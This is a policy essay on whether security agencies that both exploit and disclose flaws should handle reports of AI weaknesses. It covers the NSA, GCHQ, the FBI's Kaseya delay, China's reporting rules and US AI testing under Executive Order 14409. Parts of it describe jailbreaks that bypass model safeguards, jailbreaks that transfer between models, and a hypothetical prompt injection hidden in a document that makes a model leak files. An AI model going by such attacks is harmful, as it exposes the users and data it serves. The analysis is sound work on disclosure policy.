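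The NSA (2016) listed six new directorates and stated that both core missions remained unchanged, but did not mention that two old directorates were merging. Volz (2016), in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*, reported that the change would take two years. Some defensive staff feared that companies would stop working with them if they appeared to belong to the spying side.

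Schiff's point is correct, but it supports the panel's worry as well as the case for the merger. If the same flaw is both a danger and an opportunity, someone has to choose whether to disclose it or exploit it, and the merger gave that choice to managers responsible for both missions. There are no public figures on whether the NSA disclosed fewer flaws as a result.

The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate whose head, Anne Neuberger, reported directly to the agency's director. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that some people thought the earlier merger had diminished the defensive mission. The new directorate gave defenders a higher rank but did not separate them from the spies. The NSA said the directorate "unifies" foreign intelligence and cyber defence, and promised that it would reinvigorate the agency's "white hat" (defensive)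 work.

### Flaws the NSA reported to Microsoft

Three months later, in January 2020, Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, which computers use to confirm where a program or website comes from. An attacker who forged a certificate could have passed off a malicious program as genuine. The flaw would have been useful to a spy agency, but the NSA's new directorate reported it to Microsoft, and the NSA agreed for the first time to let the company credit the agency publicly.

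In CyberScoop's *The NSA discovered a severe flaw in Microsoft Windows 10*, Neuberger explained that the flaw had gone through the VEP and that the NSA wanted to build trust. To get the patch installed quickly, the NSA alerted the operators of critical networks a few days before the release, and Homeland Security gave civilian agencies ten business days to install it. This was a clear improvement on 2017, when the NSA did not tell computer owners how dangerous the EternalBlue flaw was.

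Neuberger said the NSA had shared the flaw "immediately", but she would not say when the agency had found it or how long officials had discussed it, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA used it first. She did say the flaw had caused great concern within the Department of Defense, whose own systems depended on those certificates. Part of the harm from secrecy would have fallen on the NSA's parent department, so one of the usual pressures to keep a flaw secret was weaker.

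In April 2021 the NSA told Microsoft about critical flaws in Exchange, its email server software. A month earlier, Microsoft had accused suspected Chinese hackers of using other Exchange flaws to spy on thousands of American organisations, according to CBS News' *NSA alerts Microsoft to "series of critical vulnerabilities" in Microsoft Exchange*. Attackers were clearly interested in Exchange, and the White House ordered all federal agencies to patch their servers immediately.

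The NSA may also have had little to lose by disclosing the flaws. According to Route Fifty's *NSA spots new Exchange CVEs, Microsoft issues patches* (2021), Microsoft staff had also found two of them. The NSA may not have known this, but it could have guessed that a flaw in Exchange wouldn't stay secret for long that spring.

These cases disprove the cruder claim that a dual-mission agency keeps whatever it can use. They are weaker evidence of how the NSA usually behaves, because it chose to publicise them and because both flaws also threatened the government's own computers. The hypothetical router would be a harder test, since clinics and small banks are at risk and no other part of the Department of Defense would be pressing for a patch.

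### The FBI and the Kaseya key

A government can also withhold a remedy. On 2 July 2021 REvil, a criminal group based in Russia, attacked Kaseya, a Florida software company, and through it locked the computers of other firms. The attack affected between 800 and 1,500 businesses, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021). The FBI secretly got into REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files, but did not give the key to Kaseya until 21 July.

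The FBI was planning to disrupt REvil and did not want to alert the group. The operation never happened because REvil's sites went offline in mid-July without any action by the United States. According to CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, which summarises a Washington Post report, an FBI official said a decryption tool needs rigorous testing before victims use it. Testing might explain the week or so between REvil's disappearance and the release of the decryption key, but nobody has published a timeline that would settle this.

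Meanwhile JustTech, which manages computers for other businesses, restored its clients' systems without the key. Its security staff worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month. Analysts told the Post that releasing the key earlier could have saved victims millions of dollars, although a government assessment found the overall damage less severe than first feared.

The FBI's reason deserves some weight, because shutting down REvil could have protected many future victims. The bureau was choosing between two kinds of defence. Even so, it would have received the credit for a successful operation, while the delay harmed businesses that could not ask for the key because they did not know it existed. Consulting other agencies did not prevent the delay. iTnews' *US Feds sat on REvil decryption key for three weeks* reports that several held on to the key with the FBI. The committee's leaders, a Democrat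 and a Republican, asked the FBI to explain its decision only after the Post had revealed it.

### Britain's published process

Britain has gone further than the United States in combining the two missions. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and companies on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. In November 2018 GCHQ and the NCSC published their own equities process and admitted that they keep some flaws secret. The default is to disclose. Keeping a flaw secret requires a clear and overriding national security interest, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

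The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the outside watchdog for Britain's intelligence agencies, inspects how GCHQ applies the process. In 2019 IPCO found that GCHQ was making "careful, evidence-based decisions" about individual flaws, but questioned whether it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. IPCO also recommended better oversight by ministers, and wanted decisions to refer to the NCSC's assessments of cyber risk where relevant.

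The finding about combined risk is revealing because honest officials could easily overlook that risk if they judge each flaw separately. Lawfare notes that the NCSC does disclose important flaws, including a major one it reported to Microsoft. Like the NSA's disclosures, these show that a defensive body inside a spy agency can do its job, but they don't show how often it argues for disclosure and loses.

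### Reports that other people send in

An AI incident body would mostly hold reports from researchers, companies and users. Some of the pressure to withhold a weakness would be weaker, because the host agency would not have spent months finding it and might not have a target in mind. But the agency would receive a steady supply of reports about weaknesses without searching for them, often before anyone had repaired them.

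The United States and Britain both treat flaws reported by outsiders differently from flaws that their own agencies find. The VEP exempts researchers' reports meant for rapid disclosure, and the NCSC has promised to keep flaws that outsiders report to it out of GCHQ's equities process, according to SecurityWeek. China's system has much closer links to its intelligence service.

#### China's 48-hour rule

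Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, even if they have no patch yet. The regulations also restrict what researchers may publish before a patch is ready, and forbid them to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

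In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that China's industry ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency team. The ministry is not a spy agency, but they found that the team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. A company that complies with an ordinary industrial regulation could therefore expose an unrepaired flaw to government hackers within days.

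In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world. The engineer followed coordinated disclosure by reporting it first to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the code. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

The evidence that spies use the reports is circumstantial. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft observed that hackers based in China had used more zero-days in the first year of the rule, and thought the rule was a likely reason. The timing alone can't prove that the rule caused the increase, since the hackers might have become more skilled or bought more exploits. Neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

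An older case is a closer comparison with an incident body. The Ministry of State Security runs one of China's public databases of software flaws. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, found that the database usually listed flaws faster than its US counterpart but was slower with some of the most dangerous ones, including flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. When the company checked again in 2018, the operators had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the entries it had questioned, which hid the delays.

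The flaws were already public elsewhere, so the delays mainly hurt people in China who relied on the database. Nobody published the ministry's reasons, so the company inferred the motive. But a staff shortage would not easily explain the backdating, which suggests that an intelligence service in charge of a public warning system held back warnings and then tried to conceal the delays.

The Chinese rule has not stopped companies from publishing flaws. Mosk found that Chinese technology companies published more of their own flaws after April 2026, and saw no sign that the government had tightened disclosure. But an intelligence service can still benefit without blocking publication. If the router's maker reports the flaw after two days and takes six weeks to write a patch, government hackers could have nearly six weeks to use the flaw.

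#### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components, now also requires fast reporting. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

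The duty is much narrower than China's because it covers only severe security incidents and flaws that someone is already exploiting. Even so, dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that governments would gain a constantly updated list of unrepaired flaws, and that intelligence services could exploit the flaws or hackers might steal the list. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix or other protection was available.

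Their concern about timing was reasonable. Mosk cites Jibunoh and colleagues (2026), who found that a previously unknown flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days, and an average of 34, after someone detects an attack that uses it. With a 24-hour deadline, officials would typically know about the flaw for more than a week before users could install a patch. Foreign intelligence services could make considerable use of the flaw in that time, though at least one other attacker would already know about it.

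EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. Early notifications need only describe the flaw and the attack in general terms, and the manufacturer gives a detailed account after the fix. It can also mark how sensitive its information is. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it may delay this for security reasons. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline.

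Asking for less detail is probably the most useful of these safeguards, since officials can't misuse or lose details they never received. Delaying the wider circulation of a report also reduces the number of people who could leak it. But a delay doesn't restrain the first national team to receive the report, which might have close ties to an intelligence service. The safeguards also fall short of the ban that the experts wanted. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so there has been little time to see how governments treat the reports.

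### The case for keeping the missions together

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the centre's place inside GCHQ when Britain published its equities process. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC were independent, the rest of the intelligence community would still search for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. A separate defensive agency might therefore avoid the conflict of interest but not learn about some of the flaws.

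This is a good answer to the President's Review Group, which hoped the two sides would cooperate after a split but could not guarantee it. Intelligence agencies employ people who search for flaws full time, and may find some that nobody else would. The NSA's Windows certificate flaw could be an example, as neither the agency nor Microsoft had seen anyone exploit it. The Exchange flaws are a less convincing example because Microsoft also found two of them. The agencies' advantage is probably shrinking now that software companies can search their own code with models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

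The agencies' knowledge of their adversaries may last longer. A spy inside a hostile group's network can learn which products it plans to attack, which a scan of the source code can't reveal. The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate began working with Homeland Security on this basis in 2019. Homeland Security identified vulnerable banking systems, such as those that handle very large payments between banks, so that NSA analysts could watch for hackers targeting them.

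An AI incident body would benefit from the same kind of warning. If the NSA warned that a foreign group was collecting ways around a particular model's safeguards, the developer could repair those weaknesses first. But Levy's argument concerns flaws that intelligence agencies find for themselves, where a defender inside the agency may be the only person who can speak for the public. When a researcher reports a flaw to an incident body, defenders already know about it. The NSA could pass on what it knows about foreign hackers even if it couldn't see that report until the developer had fixed the flaw.

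## What an agency could withhold about AI models

If a security agency hosted an AI incident body, the agency's hackers could use some, but not all, of the reports it received. The reports would include software flaws found with AI, model vulnerabilities, findings of dangerous capabilities in models, and developers' or users' accounts of incidents. One test can produce more than one of these. In early September 2026, OpenAI rated a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, the first model to reach that level. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the model also found two zero-days by itself during the evaluation. The makers of the faulty software could patch those two flaws, but the model could still find others.

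### Who gains from secrecy and who could act

#### Software flaws found with AI

The VEP covers software flaws found by AI models as well as those found by people. In either case, an agency that breaks into computers may gain from keeping the flaw secret, and the software's maker can patch it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure, points out that the VEP deals only with whether the maker learns of a flaw. The policy makes no commitment about when the public hears or whether anyone installs a patch.

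AI mainly changes the number of flaws. According to Aspen Digital, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. It had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, which left about 1,000 awaiting disclosure. Only 75 flaws had patches, and several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. A government body might hold back hundreds of reports for the same good reason, and anyone who could read its files would have a long list of unrepaired flaws. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, already helps run Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates the repair of such flaws, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

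Some of these flaws threaten the agency itself. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) quotes the NSA's chief as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The NSA would want to fix those flaws. But if a foreign ministry used the same products, the agency might protect its own networks without telling the makers about the flaws.

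Companies may want secrecy too. During a dispute over the terms of Project Glasswing in May 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

#### Model vulnerabilities

The best-known kind of model vulnerability is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. An agency could use one to get help that the developer forbids, though it might not need to if it had its own copy of the model or a contract for a less restricted version. It would probably place more value on a weakness that let an outsider manipulate a model someone else relied on.

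A developer that learns of a flaw can change the model or the filters around it. Other developers may need to check their own models, and a hospital can limit which files its model may open. The developers need the exact technique for exploiting the flaw, while the hospital needs only a general warning. Publishing the technique before the flaw is fixed would also give it to attackers.

A developer may also prefer not to disclose flaws in its models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by unpublished criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement. A developer that records a danger may also create evidence for a future lawsuit. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that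 its model would give instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work on testing models, so they have a stake in better terms for testers. But their complaint matters for an incident body because an AI developer worried about lawsuits might be content for the agency to say nothing about a flaw, whereas a router maker would normally be angry to learn that the NSA had hidden one from it.

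#### Findings of dangerous capability

The developer tests its own models, so it often discovers a dangerous capability first, in which case telling the developer achieves little. The people who run networks that the model could attack need a warning, as do the health officials who would have to respond to a disease it could help someone create. The public needs to know enough to judge whether the model should be on sale, but not how to use the capability.

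An agency benefits from keeping a flaw secret if its targets fail to prepare for it, and a developer benefits if regulators and customers don't find out. The government may also know more about flaws in AI models than the public does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has completed more than 40 assessments of models. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that it can look for national security risks.

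#### Incident reports

A hospital might report that a model had mixed up two patients' records, or a developer might report that criminals had used its model in an attack. Some reports would reveal the weakness behind the incident, though most would be of little use to a spy on their own. A large collection would show which organisations use which models and how quickly they notice problems. An agency tracking the criminals behind an attack might also want to withhold information to avoid alerting them, as the FBI did with REvil.

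Other users of the model can protect themselves with a summary that leaves out the victim's name. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests also removing developers' names before competitors and outside experts see a report. Government recipients with good security would still get the names. This would protect a developer's reputation, but it would also give the government more complete information than the other recipients.

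### How model vulnerabilities differ from software flaws

In June 2026 the US government learned of a model vulnerability and acted on it within days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass some of these safeguards through prompting, and their report reached the government. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

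The government did not hide the weakness, but it was slow to explain it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repaired the safeguard by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which might mean more than fixing a safeguard.

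Most of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company had reason to play down the problem. It stressed that weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. But the speed of the repair points to a real difference from ordinary software. Fable 5 is a hosted model, which users reach over the internet instead of running their own copies, so every user had the change as soon as Anthropic made it. By contrast, many Windows computers still lacked the EternalBlue patch when WannaCry struck. With a hosted model, an agency can't dismiss disclosure as pointless on the grounds that few owners will install the fix. The agency would also lose its own use of the weakness as soon as the company fixed it.

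#### Repairs that only reduce a weakness

Anthropic's new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique, but the company expects people to find more in Fable 5 and thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to them. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. By contrast, once a patch makes the router's login page check the length of the password, an attacker gains nothing by rewording the string, and legitimate users notice no change.

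Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work on many kinds of harmful request. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples. They are probably right about a particular class, but a developer could keep blocking classes for years without running out of them. An agency might conclude that reporting one jailbreak changes little, but it would also give up little by reporting it, as with software flaws when they are plentiful.

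#### Released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can release a safer version later, but it can't recall the old copies or make people replace them. Users can also retrain their copies, which may remove the safeguards. In spring 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with released weights. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) observed that people who handle flaw reports must now allow for "uncontrolled fine-tunes", meaning retrained copies that no developer oversees.

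When a model's weights are public, keeping a jailbreak secret protects little, because a user who wants to remove the safeguards can retrain the model instead. Secrecy matters more when outsiders could use a weakness against the person running the model. That person would want a fix, but nobody has a complete list of who runs copies.

#### Weaknesses that carry over

Two software products that share a flaw usually contain the same code, but AI models can share a weakness even if different companies built them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that attackers can develop a jailbreak on a model with released weights and then use it on a larger commercial one.

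The success rate of prompts developed on one model and used against another varies widely. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts developed on one Chinese model against other models. Average success ranged from 24 to 50 per cent on four of Meta's Llama models and was lowest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial systems. The study does not establish why. Even models trained in similar ways can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the pattern of weaknesses in 150 models had an average correlation of 0.64 with that of a released model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

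An agency that finds a weakness in one model has to test other models before it can judge who is at risk. It also has little reason to believe that "nobody but us" could find the weakness. Anyone can download a model with released weights and search it for months without its developer noticing.

### Why a dangerous capability fits the VEP badly

The VEP was designed for flaws that makers don't know about and could repair. A dangerous capability may meet neither condition. If a model can break into networks because it is very good at programming, there is no defect to patch, and the developer may advertise the same skill to customers. The charter excludes misused features and flaws the maker already knows about. An agency that heard about a capability from the developer could reasonably decide it had nothing to submit.

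Publication is also riskier. Once criminals read that a model can attack a certain kind of network, they know which model to steal or imitate, and the network's owners may need months to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes warning defenders privately first. Whoever finds the capability would report it to a government coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could respond. In one of the paper's examples, a pre-release test shows that a model is good at hacking, and the government and developers use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure.

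An agency may want a model's capabilities for itself. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that the NSA was using Mythos for attacks and had about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. This is thin evidence, and using a powerful model is different from hiding what it can do. Anthropic had already announced Mythos's hacking skills in April.

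The conflict would be sharper if the NSA discovered that a model was unusually good at breaking into one type of equipment. The owners of that equipment would need to know, but the agency would lose its advantage by telling them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues that if governments were using harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know", because neither the framework for testing models nor the government's results are public.

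#### Caution and advantage

An agency could keep an AI flaw secret for safety or for advantage, so secrecy alone does not show its motive. Suppose officials learn that a model can help someone design a dangerous virus. They would be right to keep the method from the public, perhaps permanently, while telling the developer and vaccine makers. If they told nobody who could reduce the danger and kept the method for a weapons programme, they would be withholding it for advantage.

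An agency may delay disclosure out of caution, until someone has taken a protective step such as changing the model or securing the networks it could attack, or for advantage, until it no longer needs the secret. It may also have both motives. It might give network owners two months to prepare before any announcement, and spend those months using the model against foreign networks with the same weakness. The two months would be justified, but the agency would have a reason to ask for a third, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the owners needed it.

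### A weakness shared by two models

Suppose NSA analysts discover that a hidden passage in a document can make some AI models reveal parts of other files they can read. One runs on its American developer's computers, and hospitals use it to summarise patients' records. A developer in a rival country released the weights of another, and that country's foreign ministry runs its own copy to summarise letters. The analysts want to keep the weakness secret and send the ministry a letter containing such a passage.

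The case might not reach the Equities Review Board. The charter's scope probably includes both models, but developers design models to follow written instructions, so the analysts could describe the weakness as a misused feature and skip the review. If they do submit it, the board would get different answers for the two models.

| Question | American model in hospitals | Foreign model in the ministry |
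|---|---|---|
| What access does an attacker need? | The ability to send the hospital a document | The ability to send the ministry a document |
| How useful is the weakness to the NSA? | Of little use, unless a foreign target uses this model | It could reveal the ministry's files |
| Will a repair reach the users? | Yes, as soon as the developer changes the model | Only if the ministry installs a new version |
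| Who could detect an attack? | The developer, if it keeps records | The ministry's own staff |
| Who else might learn if the NSA told the developer? | Staff at the company and its partners | The rival government |

#### Questions that transfer

Many of the charter's questions apply to the model as well as they do to the router. The board can consider how much hospitals depend on the model, what an attacker could do with patients' records, whether the NSA has another way to read the ministry's letters, and how the developer would react if it learned that the government had known about the flaw. Some answers might be easier to find than for the router, since a company that hosts a model knows who its customers are.

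#### Questions that fail

The question about how many versions have the flaw has a clear answer only if each version either has it or does not. But the hidden passage might work in three attempts out of ten on today's hospital model and in one out of ten after next month's update. The agencies' experts would have to test both models many times to estimate these rates, which could soon be out of date.

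The board would also struggle to estimate the rate of rediscovery for models, because the two studies from 2017 measured it only for software flaws. It should still assume that others are fairly likely to find the weakness, since anyone can experiment on the foreign model in private.

To detect an attack, the government would need records that it does not have. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The NSA might have to tell the American developer about the hidden passage to find out whether someone was already using it on hospitals.

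The question about patches needs a different answer as well. Let *f* be the share of attacks that a repair would prevent. With *r* (rediscovery) and *s* (leaks) as before, keeping the American developer uninformed for another year makes sense only if:

value of the intelligence lost by telling > (*r* × chance that the finder is hostile + *s*) × *f* × harm

The value of *f* is low for the router if many owners never install the patch, and for the hospital model if attackers can reword the passage to get past the repair. Suppose an attack on the hospitals would cost $200 million, the chance of rediscovery is 50 per cent a year, half of all finders are hostile, and there is no risk of a leak. The expected harm is then $50 million a year. If the ministry's files are again worth $10 million a year, any repair that stops more than a fifth of the attacks is worth more than the files. So if other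 people are likely to find the same weakness, the difficulty of repairing the model completely is a weak reason for keeping the weakness secret.

#### Questions that are missing

The charter has no question about whether different models share a weakness, so the NSA could treat the two developers separately. A patch for the router protects the clinics but also shuts the NSA out of the ministry. With the AI models, the NSA could tell the American developer about the weakness and not the foreign one. That would make the hospitals safer and keep the ministry's copy vulnerable, so the agency would have little reason to leave the hospitals exposed.

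Under this option, someone might notice that the hospital model now handles certain documents differently and work out why. Some American clinics may also run the foreign model, since anyone can download it, and they would stay at risk without knowing. The board would need an estimate of how many such clinics there are, which neither developer could supply.

An agency would also need to know who else learns of a weakness when a developer does. If the rival country were China and its 48-hour reporting rule covered AI models, the developer would have to tell the government about the passage. The same rules, as Mosk describes them, would stop a Chinese researcher from freely warning the American clinics. These rules are a good reason to repair the hospital model before telling the foreign developer, but a weaker reason never to tell the developer, because the American clinics that run its model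 would need a safer version too.

The board could also take questions from the draft scale that Anthropic developed with its Glasswing partners to grade jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and the score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could obtain the jailbreak. Assessors can raise the score if the developer has no quick way to reduce the danger.

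The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that an Alibaba Cloud engineer found in 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that year, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A judgement about a model can therefore go out of date quickly, and the charter's yearly review might come too late.

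A government would need to change one rule in the scale before using it to decide what to withhold. The scale gives a technique no points for ease of access if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This rule makes sense for a developer deciding which repair is most urgent. If the NSA applied it to the hidden passage, keeping the passage secret would make it look less serious and so strengthen the case for keeping it secret.

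### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Researchers have proposed several ways to report AI flaws, mostly because current arrangements are confusing. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for a broad definition of a flaw that includes safety problems as well as security holes. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting tool based on that definition after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing systems. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws, even when the competitors' models might share them.

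Longpre and colleagues' tool prepares one report that a researcher can send to many recipients, including developers, CERT/CC and CISA. It keeps no central copy, partly because a store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Researchers choose the recipients, so they could leave out a security agency they distrust, but they can't control whom CISA shows the report to. Longpre and colleagues write that central coordinators need rules that keep people's trust "across competing interests". They discuss the problem only in general terms, but an agency that exploits flaws would be an obvious example of such an interest.

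Kolt and colleagues come closer to naming the danger when they list the possibility that information could "be misused by its intended recipients". They want government recipients to have incentives to act impartially. A developer could also tell some agencies about a dangerous capability and not others. However, the possible recipients they name include the National Security Council, which oversees the VEP. They would also give some information only to government, including a list of known flaws in the software that developers use to build and run their models. A dual-mission agency could learn from that list how to break into any other company that used the same software.

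O'Brien and colleagues argue that the coordinator must not be "beholden or excessively influenced by any particular party". A host agency that also breaks into computers would struggle to meet that standard. Their candidates for host are two offices in the Department of Commerce, CISA, and an office in the Department of Energy, none of which is a spy agency. They estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, and they want the coordinator to collect only the details it needs to sort them. But the coordinator would pass important reports to other agencies, and even if it were impartial, one of those agencies could exploit what it received.

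Other proposals would involve the government early. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to join the software-flaw clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409. The security company Rapid7 has called for changes to the VEP and for standard reports on what AI models can do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks and tell all the affected developers and "relevant government entities" at the same time. Everyone would observe an embargo while the developers made repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly worry that a developer could bury a report, and simultaneous notice would make that harder. It would also give a dual-mission agency the technique before any repair existed. An embargo restricts what the recipients publish, so the agency could comply with it and still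 use the jailbreak until the developers had fixed their models.

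## What security agencies already control in AI testing and reporting

In 2026 the US government began doing much of the work of an AI incident body, though it has not created a single body for this. It ordered a test of AI models' hacking abilities, opened a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, and advised developers on what to do when a model escapes their control. The NSA has a role in all three, and it also uses one of the most capable models, reportedly for attacks as well as defence.

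### The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to test AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives this decision to the director of the NSA, but it doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their approval.

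In 2014 the White House stopped letting the NSA decide alone which software flaws to keep secret. The order again gives the agency the final say, this time over which AI models to designate. Designating a model doesn't hide anything about it, and the NSA may well be the agency best able to judge how well a model breaks into computers. But the NSA will often learn from the test what a model can do before anyone else outside the developer does. The Department of Commerce, which has its own centre for testing models, has only an advisory role.

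#### Results shared "as appropriate"

The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define the phrase, set a deadline or name anyone who could review a refusal. If a test showed that a new model was unusually good at breaking into office routers, the NSA could give the developer the full result, only a score or nothing. The order also doesn't require anyone to warn the routers' maker or users such as clinics.

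There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, which would make the next result meaningless, and some tasks may rely on methods that the NSA uses against real targets. Both are stronger reasons to hide the tasks than to hide from a developer that its model can attack a certain kind of equipment.

The order also creates no enforceable right against the government, so a developer that suspected the NSA of withholding a finding could not use the order to sue for it.

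#### Thirty days of early access

Under a voluntary framework, developers may ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected companies, which may come well before the public release. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in about a month, so an agency that had a similar model for 30 days before the software makers did could find many flaws in their products first.

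The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, use and nondisclosure, among other things. A requirement on use could bar the NSA from attacking anyone with the model, or make it report the flaws it finds. The order leaves the agencies to settle these requirements with the developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review period gives agencies time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". That phrase could mean studying how criminals would misuse a model, planning the government's own operations, or both. On 5 June Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their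 staff. The NSA therefore helps assess models that its own staff may want to use.

#### No licensing power

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Developers can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers do so. It also warns that if the scheme succeeds, federal systems would concentrate sensitive details about models, which attackers would want to steal.

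A developer might still hesitate to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government's use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. The order's limits on licensing did not prevent this because export controls are a separate power.

### How Gold Eagle handles reports

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the rest of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense, critical infrastructure operators and providers of open-source software.

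The Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse is reassuring because the department looks after the banks, which need flaws fixed, and its early public statements about Gold Eagle emphasized financial institutions. But the Department of Defense also helps run the clearinghouse, and the public documents don't specify which Defense units, such as the NSA or US Cyber Command, take part.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the clearest account of how a report moves. Suppose a security company's AI model finds the missing password check in the router:

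1. The company sends its report to Gold Eagle's intake platform, which collects flaws found with AI.
2. Gold Eagle confirms that the flaw is real, merges duplicate reports and decides how urgent it is.
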